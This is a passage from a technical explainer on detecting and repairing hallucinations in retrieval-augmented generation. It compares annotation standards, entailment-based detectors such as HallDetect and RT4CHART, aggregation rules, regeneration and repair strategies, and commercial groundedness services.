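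The labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. With the largest model, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

A noisy judge alone could produce this pattern, because one mistaken verdict can change the minimum but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were low enough to rule this out under the assumptions of their proof. HaluEval is still doubtful evidence about human raters. It labels summaries by how they were made, counting reference summaries as correct and ChatGPT's deliberate alterations as hallucinated, so no annotator judged each summary as a whole.

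The manual audit is more direct. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labeled faithful in AggreFact-CNN (the news part of LLM-AggreFact) and 40% in a set drawn from the other parts of LLM-AggreFact. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences across the four benchmarks and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

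Labels like these favor detectors that overlook isolated unsupported sentences. AlignScore averages its sentence scores, so it would tend to agree with a lenient annotator about a long summary with one invented sentence. A detector that takes the lowest sentence score would be marked wrong for correctly flagging the same summary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement with such labels measures how closely a detector resembles the annotators, which isn't the same as how well it checks support. Operators who label their own answers can reduce the problem by having annotators judge one sentence at a time, then computing the label for the whole answer from those judgments.

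### Strict and loose readings

Even careful annotators have to decide how much a source can leave unstated and still support an answer. Niu and colleagues were stricter than the "most likely" standard of textual entailment. Their category of subtle additions includes inferred details and "commonly observed norms", such as the cooked onions. Some readers would think it fair to infer from the recipe that the onions are cooked, while others would point out that a cook might use them raw.

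If a restaurant's record has no value for outdoor seating, models often write that the restaurant has none. RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination, and such cases make up 11.5% of its marked spans. A separate tag marks spans that may be true but aren't in the source, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. These make up 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in answers to questions. Researchers can use the tags to exclude either group and measure accuracy again.

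A RAG system should treat the two groups differently. A true fact that the model remembered, such as a police officer's name, is unsupported by the source even under the loosest reading of entailment, but an inference from the source may be acceptable. FaithBench's "benign" label covers both, since it includes hallucinations supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic. Merging "benign" with "consistent" would therefore train a detector to accept answers from the model's memory.

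The choice of labels also changes how language models compare. The table gives the share of FaithBench summaries that contain a hallucination under each of three definitions.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate under the first two definitions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest under the strictest. People find it hard to agree on the intermediate cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when annotators also had to separate out the questionable ones. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues report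 that agreement before the discussion was sometimes as low as 0.

A detector's measured accuracy can change by a similar amount even if its verdicts stay the same. Suppose that, of the 900 answers to questions that HHEM-2.1-Open judged, annotators marked 160 as hallucinated, but 40 of those would be acceptable under a looser reading. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much measured accuracy depends on which 40 answers would be accepted.

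| Labels | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87/160 = 54.4% | 43/740 = 5.8% | 74.3% |
| Looser, and the detector had passed all 40 | 87/120 = 72.5% | 43/780 = 5.5% | 83.5% |
| Looser, and the detector had flagged all 40 | 47/120 = 39.2% | 83/780 = 10.6% | 64.3% |

Balanced accuracy rises by nine points if the detector is as lenient as the new labels and falls by ten if it is strict. Something like the strict case seems to have occurred with GauntletScore on WiCE, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while one of its component models accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors there, many came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or rejecting a claim over a trivial missing detail. AI agents reviewed that sample, and no person checked their work.

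The gap between the two looser cases is 19 points, far more than the difference between the first and seventh systems on the leaderboard. An operator should therefore decide which inferences are acceptable in their documents before comparing detectors. Inferring "cooked onions" may be harmless in a recipe, but an equally natural inference about a drug's dose or an insurance exclusion may not be. Annotators can mark such inferences with a separate tag, as in RAGTruth, so the operator can calculate each detector's recall and false alarm rate under both readings.

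## Running the check in a live pipeline

A live system splits an answer into claims, selects source passages to compare with each claim, scores each pair for entailment, combines the scores into one decision about the answer, and acts on it. It often has to do all this in under a second.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a kettle, and the search component finds two passages:

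1. "Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days of purchase."
2. "Refunds go to the card that the customer paid with. Customers pay the postage on returns by mail."

The chatbot answers, "You can return an unopened kettle within 14 days. The refund goes to the card you paid with. The refund arrives within three days." The table gives invented but plausible entailment probabilities.

| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Best passage |
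|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 14 days | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Refund to the card | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Refund within three days | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual rule takes the best passage for each claim, then the worst claim for the answer:

score = minⱼ maxᵢ P(passage i entails claim j).

Here the score is 0.10, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. The rule takes the maximum over passages because one supporting passage is enough, and most passages are irrelevant to most claims. It takes the minimum over claims because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. AlignScore would average the three claim scores to get 0.66, and the answer would pass.

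Both operations also amplify the detector's errors. If the detector wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant passages, and its errors are independent, an invented claim compared with 20 passages has an 18% chance of passing. Adding claims to an answer makes a false alarm more likely, because the detector could wrongly flag any of the supported ones. Operators should therefore test the threshold again if they start retrieving more passages or if their chatbot starts writing longer answers.

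### Splitting the answer

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Google Cloud's commercial checking service, documented in *Check grounding with RAG*, treats each sentence as one claim and rejects it if any part lacks support. This is safe, but the result doesn't show which part lacked support. Splitting sentences into smaller claims locates the error better but adds a step that can itself go wrong.

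Yu and colleagues compared two ways of splitting answers into claims in their detector, RT4CHART. On question answering, splitting each sentence separately gave 89.2% recall and 73.5% precision, while listing the claims after reading the whole answer gave 83.0% recall and 75.5% precision. Overall F1 was almost the same, but only the sentence-by-sentence method records where each claim came from, which the system needs to highlight an error.

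The splitting model, like the step that replaces pronouns, must not correct the answer's errors. RT4CHART therefore withholds the source from the splitting model and instructs it to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a detector that is prompted to extract claims exactly as written, however implausible. But exact copying leaves pronouns in place, and Oukelmoun and colleagues name lost references as their system's main bottleneck. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims, so it can miss a hallucination near the end of a long answer.

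Some detectors check units smaller than a claim. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores each name, number and noun phrase against the retrieved text and judges the answer by its riskiest entity. This approach is suited to catching wrong dates and invented names. It is less suited to catching "Ruth sold the company to Ann" when the source has Ann selling it to Ruth, because every entity in the answer is also in the source. The method includes simple pattern checks for conflicting relations, but they would have to catch such an error without judging the whole sentence.

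### Support spread over several passages

Like AlignScore, the best-passage rule needs all the evidence for a claim to be in one passage. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives a small example where this fails, using the claim that the capital of CountryA is CityA.

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
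| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

Each sentence alone is neutral towards the claim, since CityA might be another country's capital or an ordinary city in CountryA. The best-passage rule gives a score of 0.117 and wrongly flags the claim.

The rule can also accept a claim it should reject. Suppose one passage allows returns within 14 days and another excludes sale items. Someone who read only the first would conclude that a customer can return a lamp bought in the sale, but someone who read both would not. This can happen because, under the "most likely" standard, adding text can remove support for a claim.

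Joining all the passages into one premise solves both problems in principle. In practice, the result may exceed the detector's input limit, and small models often overlook a relevant sentence in a long text. Yang and Huang look for a middle way, by joining only passages that belong together:

1. Divide the retrieved documents into segments, with a setting of 256 tokens.
2. Convert each segment into an embedding, and link two segments if the distance between them is no greater than the average.
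3. Find the shortest path between every pair of segments in this network, and count how many paths use each link.
4. Starting with the busiest link, merge the segments at its ends, unless the merged group would exceed 1,024 tokens. Busy links tend to connect different clusters of related text, which is where the two halves of an argument may lie.
5. Score each group k for relevance to the answer, rₖ, and for entailment of the answer, eₖ. With the relevance scores scaled to sum to 1, accept the answer if Σ rₖeₖ exceeds 0.4.

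Using similarity in the grouping steps is harmless because those steps only determine which texts are checked together. The entailment model still tests whether the texts support the answer, with the group as premise and the answer as hypothesis.

To test the method, Yang and Huang built a benchmark of 72,391 examples from questions that require two documents. A language model wrote the false answers, including some that combine correct facts wrongly. Each test pairs a question with a randomly chosen true or false answer, so guessing scores about 50%.

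| Detector | Alone | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| MiniCheck (about 1 billion parameters) | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | – |

HHEM-2.1-Open performed close to chance until the system grouped its evidence. On the hardest questions, grouping improved six of the seven entailment models by 7 to 30 percentage points, while TrueTeacher, which has 11 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 80.2%. Grouping helps most when the detector is too small to connect distant sentences by itself. It adds only about 18 milliseconds to a check that takes 85.

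Segment size affects accuracy on long sources. Accuracy on the hardest questions dropped from 83% with 256-token segments to 70% with 64-token segments, probably because small segments separate sentences that depend on each other.

The results on RAGTruth, where the hallucinations are natural, are harder to interpret. Yang and Huang report that the new method has an F1 of 85.8% on answers to questions, against 31.9% for HHEM-2.1-Open alone. But Vectara's own figures for that detector on RAGTruth questions imply an F1 of about 60%, so the baseline probably ran under unfavourable conditions. On answers written from structured data, only 39.7% of the new method's flags were correct, whereas random flagging would have been correct about 64% of the time, because that share of the answers contained hallucinations. Yang and Huang suggest this is because embeddings represent the fields of a table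 poorly.

The method also treats the whole answer as one hypothesis. This works for the short answers in the benchmark, but the claims in a long answer may come from different groups of evidence, in which case no single group entails the whole answer. An operator with long answers would need to split each one into claims first, then group the evidence for each claim.

### Sentence pairs and second readings

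*SummaC* (2021), which predates most RAG detectors, applies the pairwise approach to sentences. It splits a document into M sentences and a summary into N, then uses an off-the-shelf NLI model to score every pair of document and summary sentences, producing an M × N matrix of entailment scores. The detector has two versions, which differ in how they turn this matrix into a score for the summary.

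Scoring sentence pairs suits NLI models, which are trained mostly on single sentences. But it also makes spread support more common, because when a claim combines two source sentences, no single cell contains all its evidence. Combining the cells can't fully fix this. In the CityA example, a formula would combine 0.030 and 0.117, but two unrelated sentences could produce the same scores.

RT4CHART checks each claim against the source in two stages. In the local stage, a language model compares the claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in context for each window. The claim's local label is "contradicted" if any window contradicts it, "entailed" if none does but at least one entails it, and "not in context" otherwise. In the global stage, the model judges the claim again with the full source. If a window entailed or contradicted the claim,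 the prompt points to that window, but the model must still find its evidence again. The answer passes only if every claim's final label is "entailed".

In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer about a free trial claims that "verified new users can receive a one-time 7-day extension". The source spreads the evidence over three sentences:

- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
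- Only new users who verify their identity are eligible.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A sentence about the trial's length comes between the last of these and the others. With two-sentence windows, the claim is "not in context" in every window, and only the second reading shows that the source entails it.

The effect of the second reading on real answers is more surprising.

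| Test set | Measure | Local stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Precision | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| RAGTruth++ | Recall | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| RAGTruth++ | F1 | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | F1 | 84.5% | 84.5% |

On RAGTruth++, the second reading raised recall and slightly lowered precision, so it must have flagged hallucinated answers that the local stage had passed. Yu and colleagues link the gain to evidence spread over several windows, but rescuing supported claims would have removed false alarms and raised precision. The second reading seems to have been more useful for overturning the local stage's findings of support than for combining evidence across windows.

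Window size had a larger effect. With an overlap of ten sentences, F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance was 84.0% for windows of 25 sentences and 74.3% for windows of 15. Nearly all the loss was in precision, which fell from 77.2% to 63.6%. Shorter windows leave out context that would resolve an apparent conflict, and there are more of them, so there are more chances for a mistaken contradiction in one window to decide the result. The full procedure costs about one US cent per answer with GPT-4o mini.

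### HallDetect

HallDetect, from August 2026, searches for evidence at several scales instead of using one window size. A small language model first extracts the claims. The system then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, which gives at most 31 chunks. For a 40-sentence article, the chunks range from the whole text down to three sentences. Large chunks can include evidence from distant parts of the source, and small ones make a single conflicting sentence easier to detect.

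DeBERTa-v3-large, an NLI model with 435 million parameters, compares every claim with every chunk. The score of claim c is

s(c) = maxₖ P(chunk k entails c) − maxₖ P(chunk k contradicts c).

The two maxima can come from different chunks, so a claim needs stronger support somewhere in the source than the strongest contradiction anywhere else. For an answer with n claims, the hallucination score is one minus the geometric mean,

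H = 1 − [s(c₁) × s(c₂) × … × s(cₙ)]^(1/n),

as long as every s(c) is above zero. If any claim scores zero or below, H is 1. The system flags the answer when H is at least 0.5.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about a city's transit plan. In the source, the mayor praises the plan, a council member opposes it, and there is nothing about parking. The probabilities are illustrative.

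| Claim | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

Either of the last two claims is enough to flag the answer. The chunks behind each score also give a reviewer somewhere to look.

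The check is weak on neutral claims like the one about parking. Both probabilities should be near zero for such a claim, so its score depends on which happens to be larger. If the parking claim's highest contradiction probability were 0.03 instead of 0.21, its score would be +0.03 and the automatic flag would not apply. The result would then depend on the geometric mean, which varies with the length of the answer. The next table assumes that one invented claim scores 0.03 and all the others score 0.9.

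| Claims in the answer | Geometric mean | H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | flagged |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | flagged |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.49 | passes |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | passes |

An invented detail that contradicts nothing can therefore pass if enough supported claims surround it. The formula is strict about contradiction, which is symmetric, but less reliable about missing entailment, which is more common in RAG answers. Requiring a minimum entailment probability for every claim, as the usual rule does, would fix this.

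The ranges below cover the three language models that the experiments used to extract the claims. The last column shows results for the same NLI model when given the whole source and the whole answer at once.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 58–64% | 96–100% | 73–77% | 64% |
| FalseSum (altered summaries) | 53–62% | 86–95% | 68–73% | 47% |
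| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 21–22% | 82–95% | 33–36% | 29% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 31–51% | 89–98% | 46–67% | 43% |

HallDetect catches most hallucinations but raises many false alarms. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five flags were wrong. This may be partly because it takes the strongest contradiction from up to 31 chunks, so one misread chunk can get a supported claim flagged. On the news summaries, the whole-text check raised few false alarms but missed nearly half the hallucinations (83% precision, 52% recall). All of these figures use a threshold of 0.5, so part of the difference may reflect how strict each method is at that setting.

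Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test splitting and multi-scale chunking separately, so it is unclear which accounts for the gain. They also did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, which they consider the closest comparable system, and they name that comparison as the most important next experiment. For now, HallDetect is a reasonable design for an operator with one consumer graphics card and human reviewers, but it raises too many false alarms to block answers by itself.

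### Warning, blocking and regenerating

The right response to a flag depends partly on what share of flags are correct. In the earlier base-rate example, with a 5% hallucination rate, only about one in three of HHEM-2.1-Open's flags would be correct. A warning suits such a detector because a mistaken one does the reader little harm, especially if it marks the doubtful claim and links to the passages. Blocking withholds the answer, so it needs better precision or a setting where hallucinations would do serious harm.

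A system can also treat uncertain cases differently from clear ones. Goswami and Kurra chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision, then had their detector give no verdict on the roughly 10% of cases where its confidence was lowest. Precision rose from 71% to 80% on summaries and from 71% to 78% on dialogue. These figures come from HaluEval, where a model was instructed to write the hallucinations, so an operator should expect different ones on live traffic. A live system could block answers that are confidently flagged, and either attach a warning to the uncertain ones or send them to a person.

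Blocking also requires the system to hold the text back until the check is complete, but many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it. The AWS documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* warns that a user of a streaming application may receive an irrelevant response before Amazon's Bedrock service marks it as irrelevant. As a compromise, the system can check and release one sentence at a time.

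Regenerating the answer works well if the error was a matter of chance, but badly if the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, because the model may invent something on every attempt. Suppose it does, and the detector catches 54.4% of hallucinations, with independent verdicts on successive attempts. An invented answer then passes 46% of the time on a single attempt. If the system tries up to three times and shows the first answer that passes, the chance that it shows an invented answer rises to 1 − 0.544³, or 84%. Retrying once and, if that fails, saying that the documents do not answer the question is safer than an open-ended loop.

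### Repair and the reward for omission

Repair changes only the claims that fail. The easiest repair is to delete them, which can raise a support score but never lower it. If the source supports 6 of an answer's 8 claims, deleting the other two raises faithfulness from 0.75 to 1. Under the worst-claim rule, deleting a claim can't lower the score, because the minimum of the remaining claims' scores is at least as high. An answer with no claims passes automatically. This happens because the check tests whether the source entails the answer's claims, and so doesn't detect omissions.

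Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what different repairs achieve. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims below 0.5 then went through three kinds of repair:

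- Deletion removes the claim.
- Replacement substitutes the source fragment that overlaps most with the claim, and deletes the claim if the substitute fails a second check.
- Rewriting asks a smaller language model to correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The second check rejects any new text containing numbers, dates or names that are not in the source, and checks again that the source supports the text. In one case, the claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Rewriting the claim produced "She could face 15 years in prison", while deleting it also removed the supported half.

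Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged hallucinated by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged hallucinated by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged hallucinated by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
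| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |

All three judges rank deletion first and rewriting last, which matches the order of how much text each repair removes. The measured benefit of deletion varies from 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the judge. The largest benefit came from Qwen-2.5-32B, which had also selected the claims to repair. Yet it still flagged hallucinations in 54% of the answers after the system had deleted every claim it rejected. Its judgements of single claims and of whole answers are evidently inconsistent, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

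The system also edited many answers that may have needed no repair. RAGTruth's annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as free of hallucination, and the system edited 83.5% of these. When it repaired answers by deletion, each edited answer in this group lost an average of 2.7 claims. Of the rejected claims that could be matched with the annotations, only 40% overlapped a marked hallucination. Some of the remaining 60% were probably real errors, since later reviews of RAGTruth found many errors that the first annotators had missed. The study's results cannot show which of these rejections caught real errors and which damaged sound answers.

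A repair can lose information even when the text counts as retained. In one answer about a restaurant, replacement turned a claim about its "classy and casual" ambience into a complaint about its menu. The new sentence comes from the source and counts as retained text. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, and they decline to recommend any of the three methods.

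A completeness measure can supply part of what is missing. The earlier reference answer makes five claims about returns. A chatbot might write, "You have 30 days to return unopened goods. You must show your receipt. The refund goes to your card." The source gives 14 days, not 30, but supports the other two claims.

| Version of the answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 2/5 |
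| First claim deleted | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| First claim corrected to 14 days | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| Only the receipt kept | 1/1 | 1/5 |

All three repairs are perfectly faithful, so only completeness shows that correcting the period is better than deleting it. Completeness also captures the harm from false alarms, because it falls if the detector wrongly rejects the receipt claim and the system deletes it.

To measure completeness, an operator can run the whole pipeline, including repairs, on a fixed set of test questions with reference answers and compare both scores before and after each change. On live traffic, the average share of text removed is a useful substitute. A sudden rise may mean the chatbot is hallucinating more or the verifier has become too strict.

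### Commercial groundedness services

Several cloud companies sell the check as a service under different names, but all of the services test the answer against the source. Microsoft's version on Azure can also rewrite unsupported text.

| Service | Reference text | Text under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | "facts" | "answer candidate" | Support score and citations |
| AWS | "grounding source" | "content to guard" | Grounding score and relevance score |
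| Microsoft | "groundingSources" | "text" | With correction on, a corrected text |

In Microsoft's example of a correction, "SuperWidget v2.1" becomes "v2.2" because the source gives the later version. This kind of repair keeps information instead of deleting it.

AWS lets the operator set a minimum grounding score between 0 and 0.99. Another setting determines whether lower-scoring responses are blocked or only reported. The same threshold can have different effects in the two versions of the check. The "Classic" version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the "Standard" version allows reasoning and conversational phrasing. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversation and reasoning with the Standard version, and tells customers to test their thresholds again on their own data if they switch versions. An update that omits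 the version setting returns the check to Classic, so an operator could change the strictness by accident.

Google's support score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the answer's claims that the facts support. In one example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but lists Brad Pitt beside Kate Winslet in the cast. The sentence about the cast fails as a whole, and the answer scores 0.54. Because the score resembles an average, it can hide a single invented claim in a long answer, as AlignScore's does. An operator who wants to catch every invented claim should turn on the optional per-claim scores and apply the worst-claim rule to them.

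Google's other setting, the citation threshold, controls how confident the service must be before it cites a passage for a claim. The default is 0.6, and a higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. Citations also need checking, because they can point to the wrong passage. In another of Google's examples, the citation for the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 points to a passage that does not give the year, although another passage in the request does.

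The services also differ in how they handle multiple sources. AWS combines all the grounding sources in a request and evaluates them together, which should help when support is spread over several passages. Google recommends providing many small facts rather than one large one, and lets the operator attach a title or an author to each. Those labels count as part of the reference text, so they can supply context that a short passage lacks.

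Neither AWS score measures completeness. The relevance score tests whether the response addresses the user's query, and AWS counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is. A response can therefore pass both checks even after deletion removes most of its content, as long as what remains is accurate and on topic.
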